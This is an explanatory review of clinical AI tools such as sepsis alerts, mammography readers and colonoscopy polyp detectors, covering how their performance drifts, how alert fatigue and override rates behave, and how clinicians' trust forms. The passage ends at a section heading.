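# Clinician trust and alert fatigue in clinical AI, and whether failing tools are noticed

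## Clinical AI in use and how its performance declines

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or advice about a particular patient. Some of it follows fixed rules, such as showing a warning whenever a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. A growing share uses artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in past records or images and applies them to new patients. Both kinds can be wrong about a patient, and both can get worse after a hospital installs them. Hospitals rely heavily on users to notice these problems. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that clinicians who work with AI "are generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems".

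*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert used in emergency departments at UC San Diego Health in early 2023. The alert warns a nurse who opens a patient's chart that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, and lists the main reasons for the high score. The score comes from COMPOSER, a neural network that takes in vital signs, laboratory results and other record data every hour and estimates the risk of sepsis over the next four hours. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that sepsis treatment or workup is already in progress, or that the nurse will notify the physician immediately. The first answer silences the alert for that patient for eight hours, and either of the others silences it for twelve. In earlier testing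 at the same sensitivity, about one flagged patient in five had sepsis.

An alert is any message, prompt or on-screen mark that a tool uses to draw a clinician's attention. A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it recommends. An override may be right or wrong. When four in five alerts are false, for example, a good nurse will override many of them.

### What the clinician sees

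Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. One raised a sepsis alert in real time, while another put deteriorating patients on a list for the ward team to review, without interrupting anyone. Risk scores of this kind are common in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). That model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score that crosses a threshold triggers an alert.

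Image readers work on scans and photographs. Transpara, a mammography tool, scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and marks on the image those that score above a threshold, which is 60 by default. It also gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10 (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). The radiologist looks at the same image and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 US authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. Authorisation does not show that anyone uses the device. About a quarter of the entries were for imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, whose users may be less aware that they contain AI.

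Language models give advice on diagnosis and treatment, and draft notes, letters and replies to patients. No alert marks an error in a draft, so the clinician has to read the fluent text, find any error or omission, and correct it before signing. There is still little evidence on the models' advice in ordinary use, but *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a review of 1,469 consultations in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final documentation. In 118 consultations, the model's advice fully removed an existing risk.

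Some systems combine different kinds of tool. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes an extension of COMPOSER that passes uncertain scores to a language model, which proposes likely diagnoses. If severe sepsis is among the top five and the model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection, the nurse gets an alert, as with a high score.

### How often an alert is right

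Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it comes closest to what a clinician experiences, because it is the chance that the alert now on the screen is right. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

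PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line counts the correct flags. The bottom line adds the false ones.

The running example is an invented hospital with 2,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, a prevalence of 5%. Its tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. The tool flags 80 of the 100 septic patients and misses 20. It also flags 15% of the 1,900 patients without sepsis, which makes 285 false alerts. Only 80 of the 365 alerts are true, so the PPV is 22%. Most alerts are false even though the tool is right about most patients, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 19 to 1.

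Real tools perform about this well, and often slightly worse. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% for the second Epic model in three Boston-area hospitals, where the prevalence of sepsis was 3.3%. Counting each hospital stay once gave a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. The PPV fell to about 4% when the researchers judged every prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four health systems to catch 60% of sepsis cases and found PPVs between 13% and 26%.

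### Why performance declines

Degradation is any worsening of a deployed tool's performance, gradual or sudden. As Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a model that nobody alters after release can still degrade because the hospital around it keeps changing. Statisticians classify these changes using X, the information a tool takes in, and Y, the outcome it predicts. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish changes in the mix of inputs, P(X), in how common the outcome is, P(Y), and in what the inputs imply about the outcome, P(Y|X).

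A model's inputs change when a hospital's patients change. An urban hospital may buy a group of rural practices, for example, and start admitting people unlike those in the training data. In the Boston figures, the Epic model's specificity at the same threshold was 99.2% in patients under 34 and 67.8% in patients over 69. A hospital whose patients grew older would probably see many more false alerts, even if nobody changed the software.

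PPV depends on prevalence. Suppose sepsis cases in the invented hospital fall from 100 to 40 while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The tool now produces 32 true alerts and 294 false ones, and PPV drops from 22% to 10%. The total number of alerts falls only from 365 to 326, so a count of alerts would give little hint that PPV had more than halved.

Changes in disease and in medical practice can alter what a model's inputs mean. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues explain that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Less obvious changes, such as in how tests are ordered, cause similar problems. Their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a finding that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the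 order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. A doctor's decision to order a test is a sign of worry. If the hospital then adds the test to a routine bundle, the order no longer indicates worry, and risk scores can rise for patients nobody was worried about.

Codes and equipment belong to departments that may not know a model depends on them. When American insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the standard diagnosis codes, the apparent prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories changed abruptly by more than 20%, according to research cited in the same supplement. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial AI reader over three years of past mammograms from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Midway through that period, technicians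 had upgraded the software on four of the X-ray units. The AI stayed the same, but the share of women it would have recalled each month rose from 8–13% to 24–39%. The radiologists who read the original images showed no such jump in recalls, and they had no reason to think the images had changed.

That study covered one product at one centre and was retrospective, so no woman was recalled for tests because of it. But the conditions that could cause the same problem elsewhere are widespread. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 British machines and found that image-processing settings and software versions differ between sites and over time, although it did not measure the effect on AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google tried its mammography AI at 12 British sites without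 letting it influence care, the team found a shift in the data that required a new threshold.

Vendors also change the tools. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis which found that 44.9% of US-authorised radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. Updates often improve a tool. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), the older version gave a high risk score to 642 of 737 cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 689. But a radiologist who has spent a year learning what a high score tends to mean must relearn it after the update. Changes in language models can be harder to see. Guan and colleagues note that when researchers gave GPT-4, an older model, the same radiology examination questions several months apart, it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time.

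All four systems Kopanitsa studied got worse over 18 to 24 months, with no change to the models or their thresholds. The decline tracked missing and late data more closely than it tracked patient demographics, which suggests that workflow was the cause, though the study can only show an association. Calibration, the match between predicted risk and observed frequency, usually declined first. In its first six months, the ward deterioration tool still ranked patients by risk almost as well as it had in validation, but its probabilities had already become less accurate. Performance has also declined on a larger scale, including in a Veterans Health Administration model whose PPV fell over time.

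Most of these cases are drift, meaning that performance declined because patients, practice or data changed after developers built the tool. A malfunction is a failure to work as designed, such as when a code change stops an alert from firing. Finlayson and colleagues use "malfunction" for both, and the two can be hard to tell apart when a record-system upgrade redefines a variable. Drift can also be sudden, as when the Scottish recall rate jumped as soon as each machine was upgraded. The distinction matters because engineers can undo a faulty code change, whereas drift may require changing the threshold, retraining the tool or retiring it.

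Users can see only cruder signs of decline, either alerts that should not have fired (excess alerts) or the absence of alerts that should have (missing alerts). Excess alerts are easier to notice because they annoy users.

### From a wrong output to a repair

Clinicians' trust in a tool can differ from their reliance on it. Trust is the belief that the tool will be right or useful in the case at hand, and reliance is acting on its output. In San Diego, nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify the physician. Their responses show reliance, or at least the intention to act, but they don't show whether the nurses believed the score. A nurse may think an alert is wrong and call anyway because calling is the safe choice, so steady responses to alerts are weak evidence that nobody has doubts.

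Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace a fault forwards, from its source through the AI's output and the clinician's response to a decision and possibly to harm. For a clinician to catch a decline, information also has to travel back from the patient to the people who run the tool. Six things have to go right:

1. The clinician sees the output. COMPOSER's alert appears only when a nurse has the chart open, and a missing alert leaves nothing to see.
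2. The clinician considers it. Alert fatigue, a fall in response caused by the number, repetition or frequent irrelevance of alerts, works against this. So does automation bias, which means following a wrong output or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.
3. The clinician learns the outcome. In Kopanitsa's systems, confirmation took 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for an outpatient diagnosis. By then the patient may be on another ward or at home.
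4. The clinician recognises a pattern. In the invented hospital 285 alerts are false when the tool is working normally, so one more proves nothing. The San Diego nurses met an average of 1.65 alerts a month each. Feng and colleagues point out that a lasting shift typically shows only in a stream of observations, not in single cases.
5. The clinician reports it, which takes time and some confidence that the tool, and not the clinician, is at fault.
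6. Someone with authority acts. Michigan had a committee that could switch the sepsis model off.

If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). The 80% figure is also invented, and a real hospital has many clinicians who could each spot the same decline. Having more observers makes it more likely that someone recognises a pattern, but it doesn't help if their reports never reach anyone who can change the tool.

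## How alert volume and false alarms reduce clinicians' response

Hospital software and equipment produce more alerts than anyone could examine individually. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, cites an academic hospital where intensive-care monitors gave 187 warnings per patient per day. It also cites a study of veterans' primary care in which clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. Most such warnings need no action, and clinicians who get used to ignoring them may also ignore the few that matter. Most research on this problem concerns rule-based alerts about drugs and preventive care, though some evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy.

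### Cry wolf, overload and habituation

Clinicians could respond to a smaller share of alerts for three reasons. One is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less because most earlier alerts were false. Psychologists have described a version of this called probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it has proved true. If one alert in five is true, they act on roughly one in five. If this is right, clinicians should respond more often when a tool's positive predictive value (PPV) rises, even if it fires just as often, and less often when its PPV falls.

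The seriousness of the condition probably also affects how clinicians respond to false alarms. In interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), one clinician would accept false positives when the condition was serious. Another could not recall ever catching a new case of sepsis because of the hospital's sepsis flag.

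Overload is a shortage of time and attention. A doctor who gets five messages during a short visit may skip a correct one that they would have followed on a quieter day. If overload is the cause, doctors should respond to alerts less often as they get more alerts per visit, see more patients or treat more complex illnesses, and the accuracy of the particular alert should make little difference.

Habituation, or desensitisation, is a weakening response to something that recurs in the same form. If clinicians habituate to an alert, they should respond most in the first weeks after its launch and progressively less after that, even if its accuracy and the number of other alerts stay constant. Changing the alert's appearance should then restore some of the response, though not for long if the alert is usually wrong.

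### Evidence from primary care

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested these predictions using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The alerts followed fixed rules. Some were reminders about vaccines, screening and chronic disease, usually shown when the clinician opened a chart, and others warned of drug interactions and allergies. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

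Clinicians who saw more patients or held more visits in a year accepted reminders at about the same rate as their colleagues. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. For example, if clinicians who averaged three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, those who averaged four would accept about 14%.

About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 52% for those who had first accepted it.

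The researchers found little evidence of habituation over time. Only six new reminders ran long enough and reached enough clinicians for the researchers to follow them from launch. For five of them, response did not peak early and then decline. It did for the sixth, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

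These results favour overload within the visit and the cry-wolf effect over habituation, but they can't cleanly separate the cry-wolf effect from habituation. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to check for accuracy, so they used repeats as a stand-in for false alarms. Clinicians may ignore a repeated reminder because it is uninformative or just because it is familiar. None of the three explanations fits the finding that clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. This may be because their patients took more drugs and had more complex illnesses. Because the study compared clinicians with one another, it does not show how much one clinician's response would fall if the health centre added a reminder.

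Embi and Leonard (2012) provide better evidence for habituation in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*. They studied an alert that prompted physicians to consider patients for a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, 178 physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and to between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. Fatigue may not explain all of that decline, since physicians could have referred their most suitable patients early on.

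*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) examined how physicians' responses to a single rule-based alert varied with the circumstances in which it appeared. The study covered 418 physicians and 55,649 visits over three and a half years at UCLA Health, a health system in Los Angeles. The alert appeared in the record, without interrupting the physician, whenever a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. After adjustment for physician and patient characteristics, physicians who had seen fewer than 125 alerts in the previous 90 days, excluding drug alerts, responded to the depression alert 39% of the time. The rate was 42% for those who had seen 125 to 333 alerts, 32% for 334 to 720, and 20% for more than 720.

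Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded 35% of the time when the depression alert appeared alone and 30% of the time when three or more others appeared with it. Overload during a visit therefore explains only part of the fall, most of which built up over months. Physicians may have learned from poor alerts to discount all of them, or they may have become habituated to alerts in general. Murad and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not measure how many of the other alerts were right. They also counted only clicks inside the alert, so they would have missed any physician who treated depression without clicking.

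Clinicians' response to even a good tool depends partly on the other tools in the building, and it can fall too slowly for anyone to notice. In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts per visit at UCLA doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Response to the depression alert, which had been steady at 50% to 60%, then fell over many months, without a sudden drop that might have prompted someone to look for a cause.

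These findings don't depend on whether a rule or a neural network triggers an alert, so they probably carry over to AI alerts that appear in the same record. The nurses in San Diego saw fewer than two COMPOSER alerts a month, so that tool alone is unlikely to have tired them. But what they had learned from other alerts may still have affected how they responded to it. Language-model drafts differ because they contain no alert to dismiss.

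### What an override rate can show

Reports of alert fatigue usually cite override rates. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a clinician orders a drug, and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In these studies, pharmacists, physicians or other reviewers later judged whether clinicians had been right to dismiss the alerts, and the share of overrides they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Clinicians commonly overrode an alert because they would monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before.

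Across studies, reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% of drug interaction alert overrides. These wide ranges probably reflect differences between alerts, hospitals and the criteria each team drew up rather than careless judging, since reviewers within a study generally agreed with one another.

A higher override rate can even go with better judgement. In one outpatient study in the review, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and reviewers agreed with 92% of those decisions. Clinicians overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, but reviewers agreed with only 12% of those decisions.

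The invented hospital, where 80 of 365 alerts are true, shows why. A nurse who could always tell true alerts from false ones would act on 80 and override 285, an override rate of 78%. A second nurse who can't tell them apart and, as probability matching predicts, acts on 22% of them at random would have the same override rate. But the second nurse would respond to only about 18 of the 80 septic patients and miss the rest, even though the tool had correctly flagged them.

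Very high override rates can have both explanations at once. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 rule-based allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital and found that clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Many of those overrides were probably right. Fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest fired for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

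Yet clinicians also overrode 98.5% of the alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, almost the same rate as for milder reactions. If they had weighed each alert, the severity should have made more difference. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to dismiss them. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 50% and 70% of the alerts, but acknowledge that clinicians may be overriding out of habit. If so, the overrides are poor evidence of which alerts are safe to remove.

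### Measuring fatigue

Researchers have not settled on a way to measure alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined a measure. That review used the number of alerts, which does not show how clinicians respond to them. Of the 22 reviews, 12 reported the number of alerts, 10 the override rate and 10 the acceptance rate. Seven reported PPV or a similar measure of whether alerts were right, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

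These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose sepsis cases at the invented hospital again fall from 100 to 40, but this time a perfect nurse handles every alert. The measures change as follows.

| Measure | Before | After | What it appears to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 365 | 326 | A lighter burden |
| PPV | 22% | 10% | Less relevant alerts |
| Override rate | 78% | 90% | Growing fatigue |
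| Appropriate responses | 100% | 100% | No fatigue |

The nurse overrides a higher share of alerts entirely because the PPV fell, and is no more tired than before. A hospital that blamed fatigue might retrain its nurses when it should examine the tool.

Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If clinicians override all types at a similar rate, regardless of importance, fatigue is a likely explanation. If they mishandle one type in particular, they may have misjudged its importance, or the alert may be poorly designed, and reducing the total number of alerts might not help. By this test, clinicians' response to the allergy alerts in Birmingham looks like fatigue, while their response to the drug-interaction alerts in the outpatient study looks more like misjudgement.

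Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. This comes closest to what people mean by the term, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate, which takes expert time and often knowledge of what later happened to the patient. The baseline also has to come from a period when clinicians were still paying attention. If clinicians at a hospital have dismissed nearly every alert for years, the rate has little room to fall, so the measure would show no new fatigue. Ray and colleagues describe the proposal as hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it.

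Asking clinicians about alert fatigue has a similar weakness, because a survey would count a doctor who reports no fatigue as a success even if the alerts are ineffective. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 Australian hospital doctors, some of whom reported less fatigue from alerts of little use. One said that the hospital's record system gave no effective alerts, so doctors did not rely on them and there was "no fatigue involved".

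### AI prompts during colonoscopy

Colonoscopy offers a more direct test of AI. A doctor, called an endoscopist, slowly withdraws a camera through the large bowel and checks the lining for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, cite counts of 26 or 27 false boxes per procedure, most of them brief and often caused by folds of the lining or by bowel contents. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

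Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, asked whether the benefit of these prompts fades over the working day. They analysed 1,700 elective colonoscopies at the University of Montreal's hospital centre, 880 with AI prompts and 820 without, according to each procedure's place in the endoscopist's schedule. The table gives the detection rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

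| | First to third procedure of the day | Fourth to seventh |
|---|---|---|
| With AI prompts | 49.9% (45.5–54.3) | 39.9% (33.8–46.3) |
| Without AI prompts | 39.4% (35.1–43.8) | 40.9% (32.9–49.5) |

The prompts came with a gain of about ten percentage points early in the day, but the gain disappeared later. The average number of adenomas found per procedure showed the same pattern. Prompts added 0.27 in early procedures and 0.11 in later ones, and the later figure was not statistically significant. Sorting procedures by time of day instead of by order gave similar results. Huang and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue may make endoscopists less responsive to prompts as the day goes on.

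Ordinary tiredness is a less convincing explanation, because it should also have lowered detection without AI, and that rate held steady. But the interval for late procedures without AI is wide enough to include a drop of several points. Detection fell by 10 points with prompts and rose by 1.5 without them, but the researchers report no direct test of that 11.5-point gap, which is less certain than the table suggests. If the four groups are independent, a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the gap anywhere from just below zero to about 24 points, so chance could still account for it.

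The study was a secondary analysis of data the researchers had collected for another purpose. Only an endoscopist with a long list reaches a fourth procedure, so the later group may contain different doctors and patients. The researchers adjusted for withdrawal time, the minutes spent inspecting the bowel, but they report no adjustment for the endoscopist or the reason for the examination. They also cite the benefit of longer withdrawal as further support for fatigue, which is puzzling because that benefit hardly changed in the group that was supposedly tiring of the AI prompts. With AI, each extra minute of withdrawal raised detection by 10.5% early in the day and 10.1% later, compared with 21.6% and 15.3% without AI.

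Most importantly, nobody measured attention, so fatigue is only inferred from the detection rates. Recordings could show whether, late in the day, the software marked real adenomas that the endoscopist then passed over. If endoscopists' response really does decline during the day and recover overnight, overload or short-term habituation seems a likelier explanation than the cry-wolf effect, because an endoscopist who had learned that most prompts are false would still know it the next morning.

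Two other studies did not confirm the pattern. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, alternated two-week periods with and without AI at four Danish centres. The detection rate with AI was 57.7% before noon and 61.9% after, compared with 46.7% and 46.3% without it. The benefit of AI did not shrink after noon, although noon is a cruder dividing line than a procedure's place on the list.

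Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed 1,780 procedures from two randomised trials in Wuhan, comparing the earlier and later parts of each half-day. Detection fell from 13.7% to 5.7% without AI, but only from 23.0% to 22.1% with it. However, most of the AI group used a program that monitored how well the endoscopist was withdrawing the camera, with or without polyp prompts. Among the 268 patients whose endoscopists had only the prompts, detection fell from 25.3% to 14.7%, though the difference was not statistically significant. This fall resembles the one in Montreal, but in Wuhan detection also fell without AI, which suggests tiredness or hurry.

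The case for fatigue within a single day is therefore weak, but there is somewhat stronger evidence that false prompts do harm. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI systems used by the same group of endoscopists in Seoul, with 3,047 patients in all. Both systems had found every lesion in standalone tests, but system A had a false-positive rate of 3.2% and system B had a rate of 0.6%. The endoscopists found adenomas in 44.3% of patients without AI, 43.4% with system A and 50.4% with system B, so only the system with fewer false positives improved on ordinary colonoscopy. After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, patients examined with system B were 17% more likely to have an adenoma found than those examined with system A.

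Chung and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may have paid less attention to real prompts after too many false ones, a cry-wolf effect. But the rate at which endoscopists removed tissue that turned out not to be a true lesion was 29.2% with system A, compared with 23.8% without AI and 21.3% with system B, so they were still acting on some of the false prompts. Distraction may explain the results better than disbelief, since an endoscopist who keeps checking false boxes has less attention left for the rest of the bowel. System A produced ten times as many false boxes as system B lasting between a tenth of a second and a second, which is long enough to draw the eye. The two systems may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

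Interviews support both explanations. Barkun and colleagues, who include one of the Montreal researchers, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. False alarms had lowered their trust and made the work more tiring. Some had learned to ignore false prompts, and others had switched the software off. Buyers may find false alarms hard to avoid, because *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer-aided detection (CADe) software* (2025) found that the three most sensitive products also gave the most false positives.

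Even so, the prompts appear to help on average. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that supplied AI systems to randomly selected American veterans' hospitals. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose by four percentage points at the hospitals that adopted the systems and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Any fatigue among those endoscopists may have reduced the benefit but did not cancel it.

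### Alerts that nobody reads

Clinicians often close alerts so quickly that they can hardly have considered them. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) covers 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics in North Carolina. Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient alerts in under three seconds. The typical clinician saw only 12 pop-ups a month and spent less than a minute on them in total, so the time they took up is unlikely to explain why clinicians closed them so quickly.

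Clinicians who dismiss an alert quickly may still have considered it. They kept patient-safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as other kinds, although some of those alerts also took longer to answer. The median time for the health system's new alert about high blood pressure fell from ten seconds to six by the third month. Clinicians could have learned to read it faster or stopped reading it. The researchers thought habit was the more likely explanation for alerts closed in under two seconds.

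That distinction matters if a hospital expects its clinicians to notice when a tool gets worse. A nurse can learn something about a sepsis tool by deciding that an alert is wrong and later hearing that the patient did have sepsis, or by acting on an alert and finding nothing. A nurse who closes the alert unread has no judgement to compare with the outcome, so that nurse's experience would be the same whether PPV in the invented hospital fell from 22% to 10% or rose to 50%.

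The hospital would not learn much from its records either. Clinicians in Birmingham already overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, so the override rate could have risen by only 1.1 percentage points even if every remaining alert had become false. Extra false alarms from a failing tool are also likely to make clinicians read fewer alerts, just when the hospital most needs someone to notice that the alerts are wrong.

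## How clinicians' trust changes with experience of a tool

Clinicians who read a tool's output gradually form a view of how much to trust it. Experiments show that trust falls after visible errors. But it also depends on things that have little to do with performance, and each new error affects it less as people gain experience. Asking staff whether they still trust a tool is therefore not a reliable way for a hospital to find out that its performance has declined.

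### Calibrated trust

The standard account comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on pilots, ships' crews, factory operators and others who depend on automated systems. Some trusted the automation too much. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Others trusted it too little, such as paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

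Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to use a system where they shouldn't, and too little leads them to give up its benefits. But trust alone does not determine whether people use a system. An operator may trust it and still leave it off because using it takes too much time or effort.

A clinician's trust can also match a tool's average accuracy but be too high or too low in nearly every case. Suppose that in the invented hospital, 165 of the 365 sepsis alerts are for patients who have just had surgery, and only 10 of those are true. Of the other 200 alerts, 70 are true. A nurse who gives every alert a 22% chance of being right is correct about the tool as a whole, but trusts it too much after surgery, where 6% of alerts are right, and too little elsewhere, where 35% are. A clinician's trust is therefore calibrated only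 if it matches the tool's reliability in the case at hand.

Trust also has to change when a tool's performance does. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "temporal specificity" (unrelated to the statistical measure) for how closely it follows changes over time. If the hospital's PPV fell from 22% to 10% and the nurse's estimate fell only to 20%, the nurse would now trust the tool far too much because their opinion had barely changed.

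### Where trust comes from

People begin to trust or distrust a tool before they have seen it work. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of a system's purpose started with strong faith in it and only later came to judge it by its predictability. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to judge a language model's advice on 21 fictional patients. Similarly, those who had said beforehand that they would like to use AI in their work rated individual recommendations higher. Clinicians gave lower ratings when they found a case hard to diagnose, which may partly reflect doubts about their own judgement.

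Colleagues' opinions can outweigh experience. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms (the cry-wolf effect), but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. The participants were not clinicians, but clinicians often discuss which alerts are worth reading, so a well-liked tool could probably keep its reputation for some time after it began to fail.

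Clinicians also compare a tool's output with their own judgement, which is often the only check available at the time. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that access to AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence. Two readings of one image are rarely independent, since a shadow that misleads the radiologist may also mislead the software. Agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, and a radiologist who judges a tool by how often it agrees with them will think well of one that makes the same mistakes they do.

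Seeing how a tool reached its answer seems to help physicians accept correct answers more than it helps them spot wrong ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged two versions of o3, an older OpenAI model. One version used tools and showed steps that the physicians could check. Physicians distrusted 4.6% of correct outputs from that version and 52.9% from the other. They trusted 23.9% and 27.4% of incorrect outputs, respectively. The versions may also have differed in how convincing their answers were.

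Most clinicians cannot examine a model themselves, so they rely on the institution that installed it. Lee and See compare this to the trust people place in an engineer they have never met, which rests on the training and regulation behind the job. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, found the same habit in interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. Most of the clinicians said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess an AI system and left that to developers, review boards and regulators. One complained that European device rules had no real clinical validation step comparable to the phases of a drug trial.

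It is sensible for clinicians to leave monitoring to the hospital as long as the hospital keeps checking the tool. But if the hospital relies on clinicians to notice a decline in the tool's performance, and they assume the hospital is monitoring it, nobody may be checking.

### Do errors count for more than successes?

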